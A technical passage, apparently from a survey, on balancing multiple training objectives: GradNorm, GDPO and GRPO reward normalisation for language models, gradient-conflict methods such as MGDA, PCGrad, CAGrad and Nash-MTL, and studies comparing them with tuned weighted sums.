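Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, found a weakness in this approach. The weights are roughly 1 / Lᵢ, so they grow rapidly as the losses fall. This makes the training steps larger and larger, and in their tests performance soon deteriorated. GradNorm instead balances the gradients. At each step it measures Gᵢ, the length of the gradient of wᵢLᵢ in the last layer that the tasks share, and moves the weights to reduce

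Σ | Gᵢ − Ḡ × rᵢ^α |.

Ḡ is the average gradient length. The ratio rᵢ is the fraction of task i's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks, so it is above one for tasks learning more slowly than average. The program treats the target Ḡ × rᵢ^α as fixed while it adjusts the weights, then rescales the weights to sum to the number of tasks.

With α = 0, GradNorm equalises the gradient lengths. If two tasks have unweighted gradients of length 10 and 1, their weights move towards 0.18 and 1.82. A positive α also pushes the tasks towards the same rate of learning. If the first loss has fallen to 50% of its initial value and the second to 90%, then at α = 1.5 the second task's target gradient is 2.4 times as long as the first's.

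On indoor scenes, GradNorm with α = 1.5 reduced the errors on all three tasks compared with equal weights. The depth error, for example, fell from 0.944 to 0.925 metres. In *When Losses Align*, Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026) found that GradNorm was the strongest of the older methods they tested on sequences of events such as bank transactions. With a Transformer, GradNorm averaged 76.14 over five datasets, compared with 75.39 for equal weights. But on one of them, the hospital dataset MIMIC-III, GradNorm scored 87.12 and equal weights scored 89.37, so balanced gradients are not always the most useful ones. Karpukhin and Savchenko's own method, which chooses weights to help a specified final task, averaged 77.08.

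Neither older method accounts for a user's preference. If a user asks for 80% of one objective and 20% of another, GradNorm will cancel that weighting by pulling the gradients back towards equal size. The target sizes would have to be in the ratio 80 to 20 to preserve it.

### Rescaling the rewards of a language model

The simplest correction for language models is to rescale each reward once, before training. A developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the reference model, measure how much each reward typically varies among responses to the same prompt, and divide the reward by that amount. The variation is measured within prompts because harmlessness scores, for example, may differ greatly between questions about cooking and questions about weapons but only a little among the answers to any one question. Dividing by the overall spread would then give harmlessness too little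 influence.

This keeps constant how much gain in one reward offsets a given loss in another. However, the rewards' spreads change during training, so rewards that start with equal influence may later have unequal influence.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, recompute the scale for every group of responses. For each reward k, the program calculates

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ,

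and then adds up w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … . Ichihara and colleagues had already published this step without the weights. GDPO also normalises the sum over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without this last step, training sometimes failed to converge.

The table compares GRPO with GDPO before the batch step, for two responses and two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1.

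| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Dividing by n gives ±1 and ±2 instead of ±0.71 and ±1.41.)

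GRPO gives the same advantage to a response that outscores the others in its group on one reward as to a response that outscores them on both, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap in total reward. GDPO gives a larger advantage to the response that scores higher on both.

The paper also claims that GDPO does better than GRPO when three responses have first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1). GRPO gets no training signal here because each response's rewards add up to 1. But each second reward is one minus the first, so at equal weights GDPO's two normalised values cancel and it gets no signal either.

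Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions, make a related argument about rewards that vary continuously. They prove that, with the other responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage depends only on a response's total reward, so responses with the same total get the same advantage even if they make different trade-offs. This is a defect only if the developer wants to treat those trade-offs differently. If the weights are exchange rates, two responses with the same weighted sum are equally good by definition.

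### GDPO's experiments

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. They scored the output format with a reward of 0 or 1 and the tool calls with a reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.81% accuracy and used the correct format 80.66% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 points higher on accuracy and 0.6 points higher on format. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also separates the first two rows of the table above, but the smaller model trained this way never produced the correct format.

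The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so some of GDPO's gain may come from correcting the difference in scale. Comparing GDPO with GRPO on rewards rescaled once would have tested this, but the paper compares GDPO only with standard GRPO and with GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

Scale differences of that kind can't explain the results in mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1. The first was for a correct answer and the second for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

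| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Shortening answers reduced accuracy with both methods, but less with GDPO. GRPO was more accurate on two of the four other mathematics tests for DeepSeek-R1-7B and on two for Qwen3-4B, although GDPO always had fewer over-long answers.

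For coding, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for passing tests and for short, correct programs. GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, for example 48.4% compared with 45.1% on Taco. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer over-long answers and bugs. On CodeContests, 2.5% of its programs had bugs, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

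### What the weights mean after normalisation

GDPO makes the rewards' influence more equal by changing what training optimises. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), Alibaba's report on an agent that operates phones, objects that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes that reward's effective weight and can alter which responses rank highest.

If a fraction p of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.4), and five of ten responses earn the first reward while one earns the second. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.3. Under the raw weighted sum, a response that earns only the first reward beats one that earns only the second, by 0.6 to 0.4. GDPO divides each weight by its reward's standard deviation, which gives 1.2 and 1.33, so the second response now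 ranks higher. For this group, the stated weights have the same effect as weights of about (0.47, 0.53) on the raw rewards. These effective weights vary from prompt to prompt with the standard deviations.

Ichihara and colleagues write that their normalisation preserves the order of preferences. They prove only that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the order. The order can still differ from that of the weighted sum.

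GRPO also distorts the objective, but differently. It divides the whole weighted sum by one number, which preserves the ratio between the rewards within each prompt but gives some prompts more emphasis than others. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that with 16 responses per prompt, GRPO multiplies the expected update by about 3.16 when 5% of responses succeed and by 1.87 when half do.

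The choice depends on what the user means by the weights. A user who means them as an exchange rate between objectives needs fixed scales. GDPO is suitable if, by giving harmlessness a weight of 0.8, the user only means that it should supply most of the training signal wherever responses differ on it.

Even then, GDPO can emphasize the wrong reward. If 15 of 16 responses are short enough and 8 are correct, then at equal weights a response loses about twice as much for being too long as for being wrong. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, equal weights on a format reward at 95% of its range and a correctness reward at 40% become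 about 0.08 and 0.92 of the total.

In mathematics, giving extra weight to rewards far from their maximum led to better results than GDPO on correctness, the harder objective, in 12 of 15 comparisons, mostly from single training runs. It also moves the effective weights further from the ones the user chose. The extra weight is wasted if a reward is far from its maximum because the model can't improve it.

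### When changing a weight changes little

A flexible enough model can sometimes minimise every loss at once, and the weights then make no difference to the result. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs, whatever the weights. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

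Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce all the losses further by becoming more confident, without trading one off against another. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the loss weights' effect, and stopping training early also preserved the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it.

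*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theory of why the effect fades. But the outcome also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weights can still help a model that fits all its training data if the loss falls more slowly as confidence grows.

These weights applied to classes of examples, but the same reasoning applies to objectives. If helpfulness labels cover ordinary questions and harmlessness labels cover dangerous ones, a large model may learn both sets, and changing the weights will then have little effect. The weights still matter where the two objectives disagree about the same responses.

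#### Normalisation can cancel a weight

In GRPO, a weight can also vanish from the arithmetic. When only one reward varies within a group, its weight λ multiplies both the differences between responses and the standard deviation:

λ(r − mean) / (λ × standard deviation of r) = (r − mean) / standard deviation of r.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to complete household tasks in a text simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so the prediction reward supplied most of the variation. Whether that reward's coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agent ended up predicting well but completing at most 1% of its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of training without the extra reward.

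The same thing can happen when every attempt succeeds. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* gives the example of an efficiency reward with a weight of 0.1, which has full influence once all the attempts complete the task. It addresses this by setting a minimum value for the divisor. If the minimum is 0.3 and the weighted efficiency reward has a standard deviation of 0.02, the typical advantage is 0.07 instead of 1. GDPO also keeps the weight from cancelling out completely, because it applies the weight after normalising each reward. With a weight of 0.1, the efficiency reward then has a tenth of the influence it would have at a weight of 1, as long as other rewards vary elsewhere in the batch.

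#### An easy reward can dominate

In GDPO's mathematics experiments, models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while their correctness score fell at first. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to protect correctness by keeping its weight at 1 and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, this raised the share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME answers that were too long only from 0.2% to 3.9%, compared with 85.6% before training. A smaller weight still rewards every shorter answer, and with enough steps the model can earn nearly all of an easy reward.

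### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

The remedy that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested is to withhold the easy reward until the hard one reaches a threshold t:

easy reward counted = easy reward if hard reward ≥ t, otherwise 0.

On mathematics problems, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. With equal weights, a short correct answer scored 2, a long correct answer 1, and a wrong answer 0 whatever its length, so the model could no longer gain by giving short wrong answers. The table shows what share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME answers were too long with and without this condition.

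| Length weight | GRPO, no condition | GDPO, no condition | GRPO, with condition | GDPO, with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the condition, lowering the weight consistently allowed longer answers, but by uneven amounts. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75. At a weight of 1.0, the condition raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, and GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%.

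Other engineers have reached similar conclusions. In the training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), none of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. One variant crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against GDPO itself. Ye and colleagues reward good language in a caption only if the caption is neither too short nor too long compared with a reference caption.

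Making one reward conditional on another also removes some of the training signal. If none of the responses to a hard problem is correct, none receives the length reward, and the model gets no training signal to be brief. For a steerable assistant, one way to apply a safety floor to each response is to give the helpfulness reward only when the response passes a safety threshold. A user's weights would then adjust the balance only among responses that pass.

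## Choosing between a weighted sum and methods for conflicting gradients

Rescaling can give two objectives equal influence, but it doesn't change the directions of their gradients, so a step for one objective may still hurt the other. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many training methods that compute each objective's gradient separately and then combine them in a way meant to limit this harm. Researchers disagree about whether these methods beat a weighted sum with good weights. Most of the debate concerns supervised learning in which one network learns several tasks from labelled examples. The tasks share most of the network, but each has its own output layers.

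### When a conflict does harm

Conflicting gradients are not necessarily a problem. On the Pareto front of two smooth losses, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless one is zero, because otherwise a small step could improve both. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, accept that the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They suggest that conflict causes harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature.

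Curvature matters because a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small step. Suppose the loss with the larger gradient is 50θ² and θ is 1. The gradient is 100, so with a learning rate of 0.02 the step takes θ from 1 to −1. The loss there is still 50, and the step may have raised the other objective's loss considerably. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, show this in an example with two parameters. From two of five starting points, ordinary training on the average loss jumped back and forth between the walls of a steep valley and made no progress along its floor.

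### Four methods applied to one pair of gradients

Two objectives with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1) conflict strongly, because the gradients' dot product is −3 and the angle between them is 162 degrees. The training program combines the gradients into one direction d and takes a small step against it. Loss i then falls at a rate of gᵢ · d, and a negative rate means it rises. If d is the plain sum, (−2, 1), loss 2 falls at a rate of 7 but loss 1 rises at a rate of 2.

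The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to deep networks, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …‖², with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and the αᵢ summing to one.

If the shortest average is zero, the current point is Pareto stationary. Every Pareto-optimal point of smooth losses has this property, although some Pareto-stationary points are not optimal. If the shortest average is not zero, a small enough step against it improves every objective. For two objectives, the weight on the first is

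α₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₂ − g₁‖²,

cut off at 0 and 1. Here it is 13/17, which gives d = (1/17, 4/17). Both losses fall at the same rate, but only at 1/17.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

1. Compute the dot product of g₁ and g₂. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
2. If it is negative, replace g₁ by g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, which is at right angles to g₂.
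3. Do the same for g₂, using the original g₁.
4. Add the results.

In the example, g₁ becomes (0.1, 0.3) and g₂ becomes (0, 1), so d = (0.1, 1.3). Loss 1 falls at a rate of 0.1 and loss 2 at a rate of 1. With more than two objectives, the program compares each gradient with all the others in random order.

CAGrad, the method of Liu and colleagues, stays near the average gradient g₀ and looks for the direction that is best for whichever objective does worst:

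maximise minᵢ (gᵢ · d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

The constant c sets how far d may move from the average. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. The program doesn't have to search over millions of parameters, because the solution has the form

d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × g_w / ‖g_w‖,

where g_w is a weighted average of the gradients. Only its weights are unknown, one for each objective. In the example, g₀ is (−1, 0.5) and objective 1 does worst, so all the weight goes to g₁. The first component of d is then −1 + 1.118c, and loss 1 falls only if c is above 0.89. Liu and colleagues chose 0.4 and 0.2 for their two main vision benchmarks. At those values, CAGrad would reduce the damage to objective 1 here without preventing it.

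Nash-MTL treats the update as a negotiation between the objectives. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, choose the direction of limited length that maximises the sum of log(gᵢ · d), a solution that the mathematician John Nash derived for bargaining problems. The direction is α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with positive α that satisfy

GᵀGα = 1/α,

where the columns of G are the gradients and 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry. In the example, α is (4.41, 1.40) and d is (0.23, 1.40).

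The table compares the results. It doubles CAGrad's directions, because CAGrad starts from the average gradient and the plain sum is twice as long.

| Method | Direction d | Rate at which loss 1 falls | Rate at which loss 2 falls | Share of weight on g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 1) | −2 | 7 | 0.500 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.88, 1) | −0.88 | 3.65 | 0.679 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.9 | (0.01, 1) | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.751 |
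| PCGrad | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.755 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.23, 1.40) | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.760 |
| MGDA | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.765 |

Each of these directions is a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂ (last column). PCGrad's, for example, is 4g₁ + 1.3g₂. A plain weighted sum would also improve both losses at this step if its weight on objective 1 were between 0.750 and 0.769. The methods for conflicting gradients find weights in this narrow range automatically and can change them at every step. They are worth using only if changing the weights during training produces a better final network than well-chosen fixed weights.

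Methods for conflicting gradients can be much slower than a weighted sum, because computing separate gradients takes one backward pass through the network per task at each step, whereas a weighted sum needs only one in total. Sener and Koltun avoid most of the extra computation by using gradients with respect to the shared layers' output instead of their parameters. On a 40-task problem, this cut training from 429.9 hours to 16.1 without increasing the error. Navon and colleagues found that the same shortcut badly hurt Nash-MTL's performance, so they instead recompute the task weights α only once every few steps, which also lowers performance noticeably in some cases.

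### Where a user's weights enter

None of the four original methods takes a preference as input. The obvious way to add one is to multiply each loss by the user's weight before combining the gradients, but the effect differs between methods. Every step in the next table has length one, so the rates are comparable. For CAGrad, g₀ is the gradient of the weighted sum.

| Method | Rates for losses 1 and 2 at (0.5, 0.5) | Rates for losses 1 and 2 at (0.8, 0.2) |
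|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.89, 3.13 | 0.71, −1.41 |
| MGDA | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.14, 0.57 |
| PCGrad | 0.08, 0.77 | 0.18, 0.45 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | −0.66, 2.73 | 0.26, 0.19 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.16, 0.51 | 0.16, 0.51 |
| Nash-MTL with bargaining power | 0.16, 0.51 | 0.25, 0.21 |

MGDA reverses the effect of the weights. Unless it ignores one objective completely, it makes the weighted losses fall at equal rates, so an objective with four times the weight of another improves a quarter as fast. Dividing each loss by its weight, instead of multiplying by it, would have the intended effect. Navon and colleagues describe the same tendency, noting that MGDA favours the task with the smallest gradient.

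Nash-MTL cancels the user's weights, as GradNorm does, because its solution doesn't depend on the scale of the losses. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, solve this by giving each objective a bargaining power pᵢ, with the powers summing to one. The method maximises the sum of pᵢ log(gᵢ · d), so the equation becomes GᵀGα = p/α. The last row of the table uses the user's weights as p. In Shamsian and colleagues' tests, varying p reached a wider range of trade-offs than Nash-MTL did. Their main aim, however, was to learn p during training so that auxiliary tasks would help a single main task.

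The point where training stops also matters more than the direction of each step. Suppose training reaches a point on the front where the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 0). At equal weights their weighted sum is (−0.5, 0), so training continues along the front in favour of objective 2. At weights (0.8, 0.2) the sum is (0.4, 0), and training moves the other way. MGDA stops because two thirds of the first gradient plus one third of the second is zero, and PCGrad stops because both projected gradients are zero. In the two-parameter example of Liu and colleagues, MGDA and PCGrad ended at different points on the front depending on where training started. Yu and colleagues argue that PCGrad is unlikely to stop in practice because random batches of data rarely produce exactly opposite gradients, but this noise gives the user no control over the result.

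Of the four methods, CAGrad is the best suited to a stated preference. Liu and colleagues prove that if c is below one, it converges to a stationary point of the average loss. They note that another objective could replace the average, but leave this to future work. A user's weighted sum would be a natural choice. The guarantee weakens as c approaches one, because the bound on the remaining gradient is proportional to 1 / (1 − c²), which is 1.2 at c = 0.4 and 5.3 at c = 0.9.

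### Reported gains over equal weights

Sener and Koltun compared MGDA against an equally weighted sum of the task losses and against a separate network for each task. They used images of two overlapping handwritten digits (MultiMNIST), faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes (CelebA), and street scenes (Cityscapes).

| Benchmark and measure | Separate networks | Equal weights | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
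| MultiMNIST, left digit accuracy | 97.23% | 96.46% | 97.26% |
| MultiMNIST, right digit accuracy | 95.90% | 94.99% | 95.90% |
| CelebA, average error | 8.77% | 9.62% | 8.25% |
| Cityscapes, segmentation overlap | 60.68% | 54.59% | 66.63% |
| Cityscapes, disparity error in pixels | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.54 |

A search over fixed weights on MultiMNIST found none that matched MGDA. Later papers reported further gains. Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 20 image classification tasks and found that adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task network raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Liu and colleagues measured the average drop in performance relative to separate networks. On the indoor scenes of NYU-v2, the drop was 0.2% with CAGrad and 5.6% with equal weights on the same network. On Cityscapes, the drops were 11.6% and 22.6%, respectively.

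In those tests, Liu and colleagues tried nine values of c for CAGrad on each dataset, but they trained the ordinary network only with equal loss weights. The comparison therefore shows that CAGrad beats equal weights, but not that it beats a weighted sum with well-chosen weights.

A result from Navon and colleagues suggests that much of such a gain can come from handling the scale of the losses alone. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules from the QM9 dataset, where joint training does badly. Compared with training a separate network for each property, results were 177.6% worse on average with equal weights and 62.0% worse with Nash-MTL. A much simpler baseline that is insensitive to the scale of the losses was 77.8% worse, so it achieved most of Nash-MTL's improvement over equal weights without any bargaining.

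### Tests with stronger baselines

Two papers in 2022 tested the weighted sum more carefully. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) kept equal weights but added standard regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They used dropout, a penalty on large parameters that they tuned for each method, and early stopping, which selects the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training. On Multi-MNIST, CelebA and Cityscapes, no specialised method clearly beat the plain sum. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.

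Kurin and colleagues explain this result by suggesting that the special methods act as regularisation. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the plain sum would continue, which works somewhat like early stopping. Consistent with this, MGDA did best on CelebA with a parameter penalty one tenth the size of the one that worked best for the plain sum. When Kurin and colleagues removed all the added regularisation, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the special methods but reached a comparable peak performance. It also brought the training losses of all 40 tasks close to their minimum, so conflicting gradients had not prevented it from learning the tasks. They call regularisation only a partial explanation and accept that the special methods may do better on other problems.

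Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead. They trained small models to translate English into French and one other language, and set each language's weight by how often its examples appeared in training. For each pair of target languages, they traced a front by training 54 models, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. They gave the special methods the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps.

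With Chinese or German as the second language, MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and the other special methods all produced models on the same front as weighted sums. In most runs, their computed weights barely changed during training. With Romanian, which had only 610,320 examples compared with 40.9 million for French, one weighted sum with weights near (0.3, 0.7) produced the best model for both languages on test data. The special methods used nearly equal weights and did clearly worse.

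The same paper also shows that uneven tuning can easily produce an apparent gain. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the best score was six to seven times as large across different choices of those three values as across repeated runs. Repeating an experiment with several random seeds therefore doesn't make up for a poorly tuned baseline.

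Published CelebA results are inconsistent. Across five papers, MGDA's average error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%. Its error is 1.4 points lower than that of equal weights in one paper and 2.1 points higher in another. Some papers also report results on the validation data used to select a model, which makes scores look better. For equal weights, Xin and colleagues measured an error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data. That 0.5-point gap is larger than PCGrad's reported advantage over MGDA of 0.26 points (8.69% versus 8.95%).

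### Harder problems and better fixed weights

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that the critics' test problems were too easy. They compared equal weights with a range of special methods, tuning the learning rate for each. On pairs of similar tasks, such as classifying both digits in an image, the special methods usually settled on weights close to 0.5, so equal weights did just as well. This held even for reconstructing both digits, where the tasks interfered so strongly that jointly trained networks did about 20% worse than separate ones, whichever method was used.

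They then made the Cityscapes benchmark harder in steps, comparing equal weights with a method called IMTL. Replacing the shared network with a smaller one made little difference. A gap between the two appeared when they added a third task, and it widened when they increased the number of object classes from 7 to 19.

To predict when special methods help, Gama and Grassi measured the average cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights did well, 0.45 on the harder versions of Cityscapes and 0.3 on QM9. But this measure also depends on the number of tasks. Gradients of equal length at right angles to each other don't conflict, yet they would give 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for the eleven tasks of QM9. A low value may therefore indicate many tasks or gradients of unequal length instead of conflict.

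Their most useful experiment separated the effect of having good weights from the effect of changing the weights during training. They took the final weights from a training run with a special method, then trained a new network with those weights fixed from the start. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using the best of 20 trials with different fixed weights. The table shows the average change in performance relative to separate networks, so higher is better.

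| Study and problem | Equal weights | Good fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gama and Grassi, one digit classified and one reconstructed | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Gama and Grassi, Cityscapes with 19 classes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Gama and Grassi, QM9 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Cityscapes | −10.6% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, NuScenes | −1.1% | 0.4% | −0.6% |
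| Yang and colleagues, NYUv2 | −1.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

On all six problems, good fixed weights recover most or all of the special methods' advantage over equal weights. The figures from Yang and colleagues probably slightly overstate how well fixed weights perform, since they are the best of 20 attempts. To obtain Gama and Grassi's fixed weights, someone must first run a special method. These weights were also less reliable on QM9, where those from the best learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%, so the table uses weights from a lower learning rate.

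#### Finding fixed weights in one run

Searching for weights is slow because each trial requires a training run. One run on NuScenes, a large driving dataset, takes 156 hours, so 20 trials would take 3,120 hours. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of good weights that are visible during training. Across 19 weightings, the better ones made the tasks' gradients more similar in length and their losses more similar in size. They also gave the matrix of weighted gradients a lower condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This ratio is high when one gradient dominates or when two gradients are nearly parallel or opposite.

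AutoScale uses these signs to choose weights within a single run:

1. For the first 20% of training, collect the gradients and losses over blocks of 50 steps.
2. After each block, compute the weights that would have given the best value of one chosen sign, such as the lowest condition number, and use them for the next block.
3. Average the weights from the last ten blocks and keep them fixed for the rest of training.

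For the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1), weights of 0.76 and 0.24 give the lowest condition number, reducing it from 10.9 with equal weights to 6.2. Nash-MTL gives weights in the same proportions. With this sign, AutoScale's results relative to separate networks were 0.0% on Cityscapes, 0.4% on NuScenes and 5.7% on NYUv2. These are close to the results of the searched weights on NuScenes and within 1.5 points of them on the other two datasets. On Cityscapes, an AutoScale step took 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 0.20 for equal weights and 0.42 for PCGrad. FAMO, a special method that adjusts the weights from the losses alone, was as fast as equal weights and did better than AutoScale on Cityscapes, but worse on the other two datasets.

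AutoScale looks for balanced weights, so it can't by itself serve a user who wants one objective to count for more.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. The papers that introduced the special methods mostly compared them with equal weights, which Gama and Grassi confirm is a poor baseline on problems with many unequal tasks. Xin and colleagues compared such methods with a range of weights and found no gain. These results are compatible if the main benefit of a special method is finding reasonable weights without a search. Sener and Koltun's search on MultiMNIST is an exception, since it found no fixed weights that matched MGDA. However, Kurin and colleagues found no clear difference between MGDA and even equal weights on the same benchmark once they used dropout and reported test results.

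The two critical papers also differ on how well equal weights work on Cityscapes. Kurin and colleagues got good results with them, although the segmentation loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. Regularisation can make up for poor weights when the network is overfitting, as it did on CelebA, but it doesn't help when one loss dominates. On QM9, Gama and Grassi found that regularisation did not significantly improve results with equal weights, while better weights cut the drop in performance by more than half.

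The effect of model capacity is harder to judge. In the small linear networks that Hu and colleagues analysed, weighted sums can miss balanced solutions altogether, which would give special methods an advantage. Xin and colleagues used small translation models to make the tasks compete, and still found no such advantage. They found that a larger model was a better use of the same computing time. Computing separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and achieved better trade-offs at every weighting.

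The choice also depends on whether the developer needs one good compromise or a particular point on the front. For one compromise among many tasks, a special method or AutoScale can avoid a compute-heavy search for weights. For a particular point, a weighted sum lets the developer move the result directly. Comparisons at equal weights are little help in choosing a special method for that point. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. A weighted sum with well-chosen weights beat all three at every weighting of the score.

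## Using these methods in language model training

Most methods for conflicting gradients need a backward pass for each objective, and many also need memory to store the separate gradients. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per entry, so keeping the gradients of three objectives at once takes about 42 GB on top of the model. Generating text doesn't take more compute when there are more objectives, because every reward function scores the same responses.

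*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by comparing gradients only in the model's last layer, but two objectives' gradients can point the same way there and still conflict in earlier layers. PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), uses the advantages to set the weights instead. This is possible because a policy gradient is linear in the advantages. Without a limit on updates, one backward pass on the weighted sum of advantages gives the same direction as the weighted sum of gradients from several backward passes.

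### Sampled responses and shifting data

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it learns from, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed set of labelled examples. Each training step uses only a few responses per prompt, and each reward is a single number for a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, so every objective's gradient is a noisy estimate. The measured angle between two gradients therefore depends partly on which responses the policy happened to generate.

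The relationship between objectives can also change during training. A model that starts out rambling can become more accurate and more concise at the same time, but once its answers are short, cutting them further removes reasoning steps it needs. By then, reinforcement learning may struggle to restore longer answers, because the model almost never writes any that could be rewarded. Supervised learning differs in that the model keeps seeing every training example, regardless of what it currently writes.

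### Lu and Jiang's comparison

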